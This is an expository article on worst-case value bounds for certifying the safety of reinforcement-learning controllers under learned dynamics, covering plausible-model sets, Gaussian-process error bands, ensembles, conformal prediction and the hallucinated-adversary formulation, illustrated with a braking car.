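# Worst-case value bounds for safe policies when the dynamics are learned

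## Judging a policy with a learned model that may be wrong

Worst-case value bounds are a tool from control theory and reinforcement learning for judging whether a controller is safe when the system it controls is known only through a model fitted to data. Many models will fit the same data, and their predictions differ in situations that the data barely cover. An engineer keeps all of these models and calculates how much harm the controller could do under the least favourable one. If that much harm is tolerable, the harm in the true system is too, provided the true system is among the candidates.

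Much of the need for worst-case bounds comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm improves a controller through trial and reward. Its methods produce very capable controllers, but without safeguards the algorithm learns how bad a crash is by causing one. Curi (2022), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Practical Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, uses the braking system of a self-driving car as the motivating example. Tests are expensive, the road and the load vary, and the car has to stop before it hits anything.

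### States, policies and costs

A *state* $x$ is a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment. For the braking car it could hold the speed and the distance to the obstacle ahead. An *action* $u$ is whatever the controller can set, such as brake pressure, and a *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Time runs in steps. The *dynamics* $f^\star$ turn the current state and action into the next state, up to some noise, which Curi, Lederer and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters*, write as

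$$x_{k+1} = f^\star(x_k, u_k) + \omega_k .$$

The function $f^\star$ is fixed but unknown. The noise $\omega_k$ is drawn afresh at each step and has mean zero. It is called additive noise because it is added to the prediction. The next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. With a reward for each step, this is a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical setting of reinforcement learning.

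The reward $r(x,u)$ measures how well the task is going. A separate cost $c(x)$ measures harm; it might equal 1 in every state where the car has hit something and 0 elsewhere. Both accumulate over time, and a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks whatever happens $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$. Discounting keeps the infinite sums finite and sets how far ahead the calculation effectively looks. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the *effective horizon*, which is 10 steps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$. For a policy that starts in state $x$ under some dynamics $f$, the expected return and the expected cumulative cost are

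$$R(f,\pi;x) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r(x_k,\pi(x_k))\Big], \qquad C(f,\pi;x) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k c(x_k)\Big].$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the noise. The dynamics appear as an argument because the same policy can perform well under one model and very badly under another.

A *value function* gives such a total for every possible starting state. For costs under the true dynamics it is $V_\pi(x) = C(f^\star,\pi;x)$, and it satisfies the Bellman equation

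$$V_\pi(x) = c(x) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_\pi(x')],$$

where $x'$ is the next state under the policy. In words, the cost from here on equals the cost now plus the discounted cost from wherever the system lands. Algorithms exploit this by starting from a guess for $V_\pi$ and applying the right-hand side again and again until the numbers settle.

Safety enters as a limit. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, a framework that Curi credits to a 1999 work by Altman, the task is to find

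$$\max_\pi R(f^\star,\pi;x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(f^\star,\pi;x) \le \xi ,$$

where the *safety budget* $\xi$ is the largest expected cumulative cost that the designer will accept. A limit on an average still leaves room for the occasional disaster. As Curi and colleagues point out, a policy that meets it can nevertheless enter an unsafe state on a given run. The more immediate trouble is that both lines of the problem contain $f^\star$, which nobody knows.

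### Two kinds of not knowing

Suppose the car travels at 20 metres per second and brakes as hard as the tyres allow. Its stopping distance is $v^2/(2\theta g)$, where $v$ is the speed, $g$ is gravitational acceleration and $\theta$ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road. This distance is 29 metres on dry asphalt, where $\theta$ is around 0.7, and 82 metres on ice, where $\theta$ is around 0.25.

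Before a car has braked on this road, there may be no way to tell which value of $\theta$ applies. This is *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of data, and one firm press of the brake pedal would remove most of it. Even if $\theta$ were known exactly, two stops from the same speed would end in slightly different places because of gusts, bumps and grit. This scatter is *aleatoric uncertainty*, which is randomness in the system itself. More data would show how wide the scatter is, but not exactly where the next stop will end.

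Gathering data can greatly reduce uncertainty about the dynamics. *Autonomous Emergency Braking With Driver-In-The-Loop* (2024) describes a car that varies the torque at its wheels to learn about the road. On one surface, the standard deviation of its estimate of the maximum tyre force fell by more than 99.998 per cent, to 6.8 newtons.

Both definitions need qualification. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that the split depends on the chosen class of models, so a richer model that tracked the grit would make some of the "noise" learnable. "More data" also has to mean data of the right kind. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a case in which all the training data come from one situation while a hidden coin flip determines the outcome in another. More data from the first situation never reduces the uncertainty about the second, but a single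 observation of the second removes it. Similarly, data from a million stops on dry asphalt may give no information about stopping on ice.

The distinction matters for prediction because noise partly cancels over a run, while errors from ignorance may not. Random errors of 1 centimetre per step typically add up to about 10 centimetres over 100 steps. A model that is wrong by 1 centimetre in the same direction at every step is off by a metre after 100 steps. Many practical algorithms, including PILCO, an influential method from 2011, average over both kinds of uncertainty anyway. Curi argues that this fails in many scenarios where data efficiency, robustness or safety matters.

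### Why the average prediction misleads

Judging a policy takes the least computation when it is simulated only on the model's average prediction. For the car whose model gives equal odds to a dry road and an icy one, the average friction is 0.475 and the predicted stopping distance is 43 metres. If the road is icy, a car that starts braking 43 metres from an obstacle hits it at nearly 14 metres per second. The prediction is also too short on average, since the mean of the stopping distances on dry and icy roads is 55 metres.

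Over many steps, errors also feed on themselves, because each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction. Say that a single prediction is off by at most $\epsilon$, and that one step of the dynamics multiplies the distance between two nearby states by at most $L$. Then the error after each step is at most $L$ times the previous error plus $\epsilon$, and after $H$ steps it is at most

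$$\epsilon\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}.$$

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same rate of growth. With a one-step error of $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $L = 1.1$, the bound after 50 steps is about 11.6, more than a thousand times that error. With $L = 0.9$, the bound stays below 0.1 however many steps are taken.

So how prediction error grows depends a good deal on the system. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, trained neural networks on simple linear systems of varying stability. The prediction error soon levelled off in the stable systems, but in the truly unstable ones it diverged so fast that they could not plot it.

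Could one simply add a safety margin to the simulated figure? Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove a margin of this sort for systems without noise. If the reward is known, the gap between the return in the model and the return in reality is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{\gamma B}{1-\gamma A}, \qquad A = (1+L_\pi)L_f, \quad B = (1+L_\pi)L_r,$$

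where $\epsilon$ is again the model's largest one-step error at any state and action, and $L_f$, $L_r$ and $L_\pi$ limit how sharply the dynamics, the reward and the policy respond to a change in their inputs. The result requires $\gamma A < 1$, which is demanding: at $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L_\pi = 1$, $L_f$ has to stay below about 0.51. Timor and colleagues checked a version that also allows for errors in a learned reward on 525 test configurations. It held in every one, but at the median it was about 65 times the actual gap. A margin that size would condemn many perfectly good policies.

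### Policies that live off the model's mistakes

All this concerns a policy fixed in advance. The model's score is less reliable when an algorithm uses it to choose the policy. If a hundred policies have equal true value, and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the highest-scoring policy will score about 2.5 above its true value on average. Searching for high scores is partly a search for places where the model errs in the policy's favour, and researchers call the result *model exploitation*.

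Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a network on 10,000 episodes of random play to imitate a level of the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs. They then trained a controller entirely inside the imitation. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. With almost no randomness in the imitation, the controller averaged 2,086 inside it and 193 in the real game, slightly worse than random play at 210. It scored so high in the imitation because the monsters there failed to shoot. Adding randomness made the imitation's flaws harder to exploit. At the best setting, the controller averaged 918 inside the imitation and 1,092 in the real game.

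Larger models still have this problem. *GroundedDream* (2026) compared robot policies of differing skill in learned world models and in a conventional simulator. Two of the learned models systematically overestimated success, especially for the weaker policies, which a safety test most needs to catch. The problem also occurs in text environments. In an example from *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), a language model simulating a text adventure returned a message that the player could not dance in a closet, yet it awarded ten points for the attempt. The next decision treated those points as real.

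In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026) prove a result that underlies this pattern. They call a pair of models exploitable if the two models rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They study finite Markov decision processes and sets of policies that include every small variation of some policy. On such a set, a learned model either ranks all policies exactly as they rank in reality or reverses at least one pair, apart from degenerate cases in which all policies score the same. Restricting attention to near-optimal policies does not rule out these reversals.

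How much a reversal can matter depends on the horizon. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the two models' probabilities for the next state never differ by more than $\delta$. If the models rank two policies in opposite orders, then in at least one of the models the policies' values differ by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$. For $\delta = 0.001$, this bound is 0.1 out of a largest possible return of 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$, and 10 out of 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The actual difference may be much smaller.

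*Dream-MPC* (2026) reports little difference between predicted and actual returns on a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, probably because the method plans only a short way ahead and replans at every step. Retraining the model also helps. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026), a game-playing policy trained in long imagined episodes while new data from its real games corrected the model in the states the policy visited. Retraining this way is a problem for a car, because someone has to run the policy on the road before knowing whether it is safe.

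### Keeping every plausible model and taking the worst

The alternative is to evaluate each policy under every dynamics function that is plausible given the data, rather than under a single model. In practice, this set $\mathcal{M}$ contains every function whose predictions stay within an error band around the learned model. A policy's *pessimistic cost-value* is its largest expected cumulative cost under any function in $\mathcal{M}$, and the policy passes if that value is within the safety budget. For the car that could be on asphalt or ice, this means leaving 82 metres to stop.

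Worst-case reasoning is older than learned models. In minimax control, also known as $H_\infty$ control, engineers design against an adversary who picks the most damaging disturbance. Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) extended this reasoning to Markov decision processes with uncertain transition probabilities. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020) made the search over plausible models practical for continuous systems and neural networks, but they searched for the best case, to guide exploration. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curi, Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) added a search for the worst case.

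Why the result is a bound takes one line. A maximum over a set is at least as large as the value at any member, and a minimum is at most as large. So whenever $f^\star$ belongs to $\mathcal{M}$,

$$C(f^\star,\pi;x) \le \max_{f\in\mathcal{M}} C(f,\pi;x) \quad\text{and}\quad R(f^\star,\pi;x) \ge \min_{f\in\mathcal{M}} R(f,\pi;x).$$

The same computation, run on costs or on rewards, gives a ceiling on harm or a floor under performance.

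These inequalities also hold for every policy at once, so they remain valid even if an algorithm tries a million policies and keeps the one with the best worst case. The search can still find errors in the average model, but they cannot make the worst case better than the policy's true performance as long as the true dynamics $f^\star$ are in $\mathcal{M}$. That condition holds at best with high probability.

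A single guarantee for all models does not force the car to behave the same way on all roads. In *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, Saligrama (2026) stresses that the same policy has to be safe under every model that is plausible at the outset, but that the policy may respond to what it observes. In Saligrama's braking example, braking as hard as possible is both safe and informative. In other systems, a safe action may reveal nothing.

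A pessimistic cost-value below the budget certifies the policy, but one above it may mean either that the policy is dangerous or only that there is too little data to tell. If the road is actually dry, the car that leaves 82 metres to stop starts braking more than 50 metres earlier than it has to.

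## Building a set of plausible models from data

The worst-case bound holds only if the true dynamics are among the candidates, so it is no better than the method that selects them. Most authors in this field use the same construction. A model fitted to data supplies a prediction $\mu(x,u)$ of the next state. For each dimension of the state, it also supplies a number $\sigma(x,u)$ that measures the epistemic uncertainty of the prediction. A *confidence multiplier* $\beta$ turns this uncertainty into the half-width of an error band. The plausible-model set contains every function that stays inside the band in every dimension $j$:

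$$\mathcal{M} = \big\{ f : |f_j(x,u)-\mu_j(x,u)| \le \beta\,\sigma_j(x,u) \ \text{ for all } x, u, j \big\}.$$

Suppose the braking car's model predicts a speed of 15 metres per second at the next step, with $\sigma = 0.3$ and $\beta = 2$. The set then contains any function that puts the next speed between 14.4 and 15.6 metres per second.

The model is *well-calibrated* if $f^\star$ belongs to $\mathcal{M}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2020) and *Hallucinated Adversarial Control for Conservative Offline Policy Evaluation* (Rothfuss, Sukhija and colleagues, 2023) both base their analysis on this assumption. The condition covers all states, actions and dimensions at once, so it is much stronger than requiring the band to contain the truth with 95 per cent probability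 at each point separately. If the errors at 100 points were independent, all 100 of these pointwise bands would contain the truth only 0.6 per cent of the time.

In another respect the condition is mild, since it concerns only one-step predictions. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause note that the model's forecasts of whole trajectories don't need to be calibrated, because planning builds them up from single steps.

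### Gaussian processes and their multiplier

The method with the best-developed theory is the *Gaussian process*, a statistical model in which the values of an unknown function at any finite collection of inputs have a joint normal distribution. Write $z$ for a state and action together. A *kernel* $k(z,z')$ sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. The common squared-exponential kernel is $\exp(-s^2/2\ell^2)$, where $s$ is the distance between the inputs and $\ell$ is a chosen length-scale. For dynamics, one fits a separate Gaussian process to each dimension of the next state. After $n$ readings $y$, the mean and variance are

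$$\mu_n(z) = k_n(z)^\top (K_n+\lambda I)^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma_n^2(z) = k(z,z) - k_n(z)^\top (K_n+\lambda I)^{-1} k_n(z).$$

$k_n(z)$ lists the kernel values between $z$ and the measured inputs, $K_n$ contains the kernel values between each pair of measured inputs, and $\lambda$ is a positive constant that keeps the model from fitting noise. The prediction is a weighted sum of the readings. The uncertainty depends on where the readings were taken but not on their values.

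Suppose all $n$ readings come from a single input, and $k(z,z)=1$. The variance at that input is $\lambda/(n+\lambda)$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. One length-scale away, $\sigma$ never falls below 0.80 however many readings there are, so predictions for icy roads appropriately stay uncertain when all the data come from dry roads.

Getting a guaranteed band from $\sigma$ requires an assumption about $f^\star$, since otherwise the function could do anything between readings. The usual assumption limits its complexity. Each kernel defines a space of functions, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, with a norm $\|f\|_k$ that *Informative Path Planning with Gaussian Processes* (2026) describes as a complexity measure. If a function is written as a sum of basis functions with weights $w_j$, its squared norm is $\sum_j w_j^2/\kappa_j$, where the constants $\kappa_j$ come from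 the kernel and are tiny for basis functions that oscillate quickly. A weight of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the squared norm where $\kappa_j = 1$, and 100 where $\kappa_j = 0.0001$. Every dimension of $f^\star$ is assumed to have norm at most $B$, a number the engineer must supply.

Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, studied how to choose among infinitely many options with noisy rewards. Work on learned dynamics has taken over their multiplier:

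$$\beta_n = B + R\sqrt{2\big(\gamma_n + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\big)} .$$

$R$ is the noise level, meaning the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $R$. The *information gain* $\gamma_n$ is the most information that $n$ readings at the best possible inputs could provide about the function. For the squared-exponential kernel, it grows no faster than a power of $\ln n$. The function is fixed, and Chowdhury and Gopalan stress that the Gaussian process is only a computational aid, so the true dynamics need not be a sample from one.

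With $B = 2$, $R = 0.1$, $\gamma_n = 20$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the multiplier is $2 + 0.69$, or about 2.7. Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99.99 per cent increases it only to 2.8, while doubling the norm bound $B$ to 4 increases it to 4.7. The multiplier therefore depends mostly on $B$, which is the hardest input to justify.

The multiplier also depends on the $\lambda$ used to compute $\sigma$, and the figure of 2.7 assumes $\lambda$ close to 1. *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) states the bound for any regularisation, and in the notation used here the noise term then has a factor $R/\sqrt{\lambda}$ instead of $R$. A common choice is to set $\lambda$ to the noise variance of 0.01, which gives a multiplier of about 8.8 for the same information gain but makes $\sigma$ smaller near the data. After 100 readings at one input,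 the half-width there is 0.27 with $\lambda = 1$ and 0.09 with $\lambda = 0.01$. Far from any data, the half-widths are 2.7 and 8.8 respectively.

The formula includes the information gain because the learner picks its own data. If the inputs are fixed before any noise occurs, standard bounds grow only logarithmically with $n$ for suitable kernels. A learner that reacts to its readings may stop measuring at a location because of one misleading value, so the errors there no longer average out. In 2021 Vakili and colleagues asked whether a better proof could still remove the $\sqrt{\gamma_n}$ term.

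Hu and Simchi-Levi proved in November 2026 that the narrower error bands for fixed inputs cannot be extended, for every kernel, to learners that choose inputs in response to earlier data. They constructed a kernel on a fixed two-dimensional domain, and a rule for choosing inputs, under which the error at one point named in advance reaches the order of the full band with probability at least 6/11. The question remains open for the squared-exponential kernel and for the Matérn family, which practitioners use for rougher functions. A reinforcement-learning agent also chooses inputs in response to earlier data, so we cannot simply apply the narrower bands to it.

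### The norm bound that nobody can measure

The earlier bound of Srinivas and colleagues had the multiplier $\sqrt{2B^2 + 300\,\gamma_n \ln^3(n/\delta)}$, which comes to about 1,600 for the numbers above and 100 readings. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) examines SafeOpt and its descendants, which tune a controller by trial while avoiding settings that might perform below a threshold. To their knowledge, every earlier implementation had replaced the valid multiplier with a heuristic, usually the constant 2. With that change the guarantee no longer holds, and in their simulations the true function left the band even in fairly benign settings. A version with a valid multiplier performed well and stayed safe when given a correct $B$.

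It is unclear how to choose $B$. An engineer may know a car's mass, its top speed and the range of road friction, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to turn such knowledge into a bound on the norm. When they gave the algorithm a bound that was too low, significant safety violations occurred. A survey, *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), also calls the problem "largely unsolved".

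Data can show that a proposed norm bound $B$ is too small, but never that it is large enough. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, recall that the smallest-norm function passing through a set of noise-free readings is easy to compute. Its norm cannot exceed the true function's norm but may be smaller, because a narrow spike between two readings would raise the true norm without changing the readings.

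Their own remedy is to extrapolate from how the computed norm rises as the samples become denser. For certain kernels, the rate at which the norm converges indicates how smooth the function is, which gives the extrapolation a theoretical basis that earlier attempts lacked. The function must be somewhat smoother than membership of the space requires, and the samples must be noise-free, so the method suits a function computed by software much better than transitions recorded on a real car.

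*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) allows for noise in the readings. The method generates random functions that fit the readings, computes their norms, and takes one of the largest as $B$. By the paper's formula, 64 random functions are enough to claim, with 99 per cent confidence, that $B$ is large enough with probability 90 per cent. The method worked on a real inverted pendulum. Its guarantee assumes that the norm of the true function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random functions, but nothing in the data shows this.

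Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm that does not need the norm. Its safety relies only on limits on the noise and on how steeply the function can change. If readings are accurate to within $E$ and the function changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then the function's value at distance $s$ from a reading $y$ lies within $y \pm (E + Ls)$. One can often get $L$ from physics or a detailed simulation. The longer paper behind this work, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), reports that the algorithm remained safe and outperformed its predecessors on several classes of test function.

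Alternatively, we can assume that $f^\star$ is a random draw from the Gaussian process, which makes $B$ unnecessary. The guarantee then averages over the functions that could be drawn from the process. The 2025 survey advises against such bounds for applications that need robust safety guarantees.

### Narrower bands from the same data

Even with a correct $B$, the standard band is wider than necessary. In the example above, the norm bound alone implies that the function never exceeds 2 in absolute value, yet far from the data the band extends to $\pm 2.7$. The excess is an allowance for noise, even though the prediction there hardly uses the noisy readings.

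*On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) removes most of this waste by treating the two sources of error separately. The prediction is a weighted sum of the readings, so the noise enters it with the same weights, which vanish far from the data. The band's half-width is the sum of a term for the lack of nearby data, at most $B\sigma$, and a noise term that scales with the size of the weights. In the example, the half-width would be little more than 2 far from the data. The method also covers noise with heavier tails than the normal distribution, but the band can become very wide if only the noise variance is known.

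They tested the bands on a one-dimensional control problem with a safety constraint, and counted in how many of 1,000 states the controller could find an action it could certify. A standard band based on $\sigma$ alone certified the fewest. The new band certified far more, and with plenty of data it also beat an older bound that splits the error in a similar way. The proof assumes the measured inputs are fixed in advance, so it does not apply without changes to an agent whose next state depends on the noise in the last one.

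Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise*, make no assumption about how the inputs arise. They also don't require the noise to be independent or average to zero, only that the sum of its squares be limited. Under that limit and a norm bound, they calculate the highest and lowest values that any admissible function could take at a given input, so no narrower band is possible from the same information. In simulations with up to 1,000 readings, their band was much narrower than a standard 99 per cent band when there were few readings. It stopped narrowing as readings accumulated, because noise that may be biased does not average out. The standard band kept shrinking, which is misleading if the noise is biased.

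Some of the improvement in recent methods comes from replacing the information gain, which refers to the most informative readings that anyone could have taken, with a quantity computed from the readings actually taken. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) notes that bounds based on the actual readings are typically less conservative, and that a controller can refine them as it runs. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the band with a finite number of functions drawn from the Gaussian process, and requires the policy to be safe under each of them. With enough draws, at least one is very likely to lie close to the true dynamics everywhere. The number of draws required in theory can be large, but far fewer sufficed in the experiments.

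### Intersecting the sets, and starting from a simulator

A learning agent refits its model after every episode and so produces a series of bands. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, keep only the functions that lie in all of them:

$$\mathcal{M}_n = \mathcal{M}_{n-1} \cap \big\{ f : |f_j - \mu_{n,j}| \le \beta_n \sigma_{n,j} \ \text{everywhere, for all } j \big\}.$$

The intersection matters because $\beta_n$ grows with the number of readings. In a region of the state space that the agent has not visited, $\sigma$ might stay at 0.5 while $\beta$ rises from 2.5 to 2.7. The new band is then wider than the old one, even though no information has been lost. Intersecting the bands keeps the set from growing, so the pessimistic cost-value of a given policy never rises as data accumulate, and a certified policy remains certified.

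This works only if the probability $\delta$ covers all the bands together, as it does in the Gaussian-process theorem. If twenty bands each held with probability 95 per cent and failed independently, all twenty would hold only about 36 per cent of the time. Once a band has excluded the true dynamics at some state, no later data can bring them back into the intersection. An empty intersection would reveal the error, but an intersection that excludes the true dynamics may well be non-empty.

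The series needs a first member, and a simulator can provide it. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* by Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), the initial set contains every function within a stated distance of a nominal simulator $\mu_0$:

$$\mathcal{M}_0 = \big\{ f : |f_j(x,u) - \mu_{0,j}(x,u)| \le \Delta_j(x,u) \ \text{ for all } x,u,j \big\}.$$

The function $\Delta$ bounds the gap between simulation and reality. For the car, the simulator might use a friction coefficient of 0.475 when the real one lies between 0.25 and 0.7. Under full braking, the simulated deceleration is 4.7 metres per second squared, and the real one differs from it by at most 2.2. Over a time step of a tenth of a second, the simulated and real speeds therefore diverge by at most 0.22 metres per second.

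If friction is the only thing the simulator gets wrong, this set is certain to contain the true dynamics, even without any real measurements. Usually there are other discrepancies, such as tyre wear or a delay in the brakes, and the choice of $\Delta$ rests on someone's judgment, as the choice of $B$ did. A hundred comparisons with the real car show the largest gap so far, but a larger one may be possible.

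### Ensembles of neural networks

Gaussian processes are expensive to fit to large datasets and, as Rothfuss and colleagues note, tend to generalise poorly when the state has many dimensions. For harder problems, most researchers train an *ensemble*, a group of neural networks that learn from the same data but start from different random weights. The networks agree where the data pin the answer down and often drift apart elsewhere. If network $i$ predicts $h_i(x,u)$, the average and the spread of $K$ networks serve as prediction and uncertainty:

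$$\mu = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} h_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} (h_i-\mu)^2 .$$

Each network can also estimate the noise variance. The average of these estimates represents aleatoric uncertainty, which the error band excludes.

Five networks that predict speeds of 14.0, 14.1, 13.9, 14.0 and 14.5 give $\mu = 14.1$ and $\sigma = 0.21$. No theorem connects the spread of the predictions to their error, so whether the true speed lies within $2\sigma$ of the average is an empirical question. All five networks may have learned the same wrong extrapolation. If their predictions are identical, $\sigma$ is zero and no multiplier will widen the band, even when the predictions are wrong.

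The usual fix is *recalibration*, which means setting aside part of the data, checking how often the outcomes fall inside the predicted intervals, and rescaling the intervals until these frequencies match the intended ones. For example, if intervals meant to contain 95 per cent of the outcomes contain only 80 per cent, and the errors are normally distributed, multiplying the predicted standard deviations by about 1.5 restores the intended coverage. Rothfuss and colleagues rescale with a single factor, which they choose to minimise the calibration error on the held-out data.

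Gaussian processes are sometimes calibrated on held-out data too. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) combines the multiplier of Chowdhury and Gopalan with a factor that enlarges $\sigma$ until at least 95 per cent of held-out values fall within $1.96\sigma$. The factor is never below 1, so it can only widen a band that was already valid.

Neural networks do not provide a valid uncertainty band before rescaling. Scaling their estimated band by a single factor, fitted to an average over held-out data, can leave it too wide on common roads and too narrow on rare ones. The held-out data also come from the same situations as the training data, so they provide no information about states that neither set contains.

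Noise also makes errors in the epistemic uncertainty hard to detect, because a held-out outcome is the true dynamics plus noise, and a recalibration test checks the spread of the sum. If the noise has standard deviation 1 and the model error has standard deviation 0.1, the total standard deviation is 1.005. If the model error is really 0.2, the total is 1.020. Detecting that the epistemic part has been estimated at half its true size would take a great deal of data.

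Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause write that neural networks are "not calibrated in general" but that recalibration can make them satisfy the assumption. Rothfuss and colleagues, however, say that recalibration does not guarantee calibration in the formal sense, and the reasons above favour their view.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that replaces assumptions about the function with a counting argument. It scores each of $m$ transitions that were not used to fit the model, for instance by dividing the size of the prediction error by $\sigma$. It then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and uses the one in position $\lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the multiplier. With 99 transitions and $\alpha = 0.05$, that is the 95th score, and the resulting band contains the next outcome with probability at least 95 per cent.

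The proof assumes only that the 99 old transitions and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is among the lowest 95 with probability at least 95 per cent. This guarantee requires no norm bound and holds however inaccurate the model is, because larger errors produce a wider band.

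The method guarantees coverage only on average across situations. Suppose 95 per cent of braking is on dry roads, where the band is right 99 per cent of the time, and the rest is on ice, where it is right 19 per cent of the time. Overall coverage is 95 per cent, as guaranteed, but the car has almost no protection on ice, where it needs it most.

Consecutive transitions of one run are rarely exchangeable, since each begins where the last one ended. A common solution is to treat whole runs as the exchangeable units. *When World Models Lie* (2026) does this for a model that predicts in its own internal representation, and also adjusts the width of the band during the run. Its theorem limits the share of time steps at which the error exceeds the band. With a target of 5 per cent, a tolerance of another 5 per cent for the initial calibration, an adjustment rate of 0.05 and a run of 1,000 steps,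 the limit is 12 per cent, or 120 steps. The theorem doesn't restrict when those steps occur, so they could all come in a row just before a collision.

Changing the policy breaks exchangeability. If the calibration runs come from a driver who brakes gently and the new policy brakes hard, the new runs follow a different distribution, and the rank of a new score is no longer uniform. Rothfuss and colleagues note that the policy under evaluation may also reach states and actions that the data-gathering policy never reaches. Fresh calibration runs with the new policy would restore the guarantee, but collecting them would mean running the policy before checking that it is safe.

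### Why average coverage is not enough

For a single policy fixed in advance, it is enough for the band to contain $f^\star$ at the states and actions that the real system visits under that policy. Average coverage does not guarantee even this. If the band is right 99 per cent of the time and its failures are independent, only 37 per cent of 100-step runs stay inside it throughout. An engineer also cannot list the visited states beforehand, because they depend on the unknown dynamics and on a policy that is normally chosen after the model is built.

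Searching for a policy with a low pessimistic cost-value makes errors in the band's width more harmful, because the search tends to favour regions where the model is overconfident. Where the band is too narrow, the imagined adversary can do too little harm, so policies that pass through look safer than they are. This is model exploitation again, with errors in $\sigma$ instead of $\mu$. The adversary also steers the simulated runs towards costly and uncertain states. Many of these are far from any held-out transition, so the computed worst case depends heavily on widths that nobody has checked. A band that holds everywhere at once removes the problem, which is why the safety theorems require one.

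The theorems and the experiments often use different models. Wendl and colleagues prove safety for dynamics with a known norm bound, then run their experiments with neural networks. The encouraging evidence for networks comes from experiments. Rothfuss and colleagues found that their recalibrated models reliably gave conservative estimates of a policy's return on a range of continuous control tasks. However, their method evaluates a policy it is given. A policy that an algorithm found by searching with the same error bands would be a harder test.

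## The worst-case cost as a game against a hallucinated disturbance

Curi and colleagues, in their 2022 work on safety filters, write the *pessimistic cost-value* of a policy $\pi$ as

$$V^{(p)}_\pi(x) = \max_{f\in\mathcal{M}} C(f,\pi;x).$$

The worst-case cost is an upper bound on the true cost $V_\pi(x)$ whenever $f^\star$ belongs to $\mathcal{M}$, because the maximum is then taken over a set that includes the true cost.

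The maximum is hard to calculate because the set $\mathcal{M}$ contains infinitely many functions. A crude approximation hardly helps, since 100 representative states with ten possible predictions at each still give $10^{100}$ candidates.

### Turning a search over functions into a control problem

The solution is to describe each plausible function by its position inside the error band. Take any $f$ in $\mathcal{M}$, and at each state and action divide its distance from the model's prediction by the half-width of the band:

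$$\eta_j(x,u) = \frac{f_j(x,u)-\mu_j(x,u)}{\beta\,\sigma_j(x,u)} .$$

The result lies between $-1$ and 1 because $f$ stays inside the band. (Where $\sigma_j$ is zero, $f_j$ has to equal the prediction, and any $\eta_j$ will do.) The reverse also works. Pick any function $\eta$ whose entries lie between $-1$ and 1, and

$$f(x,u) = \mu(x,u) + \beta\,\Sigma(x,u)\,\eta(x,u)$$

is a member of $\mathcal{M}$, where $\Sigma$ is the diagonal matrix with the uncertainties $\sigma_j$ on its diagonal. Searching for the worst $f$ is therefore the same as searching for the worst $\eta$. For the braking car whose model predicts 15 metres per second, with $\sigma = 0.3$ and $\beta = 2$, choosing $\eta = 1$ makes the next speed 15.6 and $\eta = -0.5$ makes it 14.7.

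The function $\eta$ is also unknown, but it has the form of a policy. It assigns a short list of bounded numbers to every situation, just as $\pi$ assigns a brake pressure. We can imagine a second player who sees the state and the car's action and then picks $\eta$. This player controls a system with known dynamics, since $\mu$, $\beta$ and $\sigma$ come from the fitted model. At every step the player collects the cost $c(x)$, and tries to collect as much of it as possible. With $\pi$ fixed, the action is $u = \pi(x)$, so $\eta$ only has to depend on the state.

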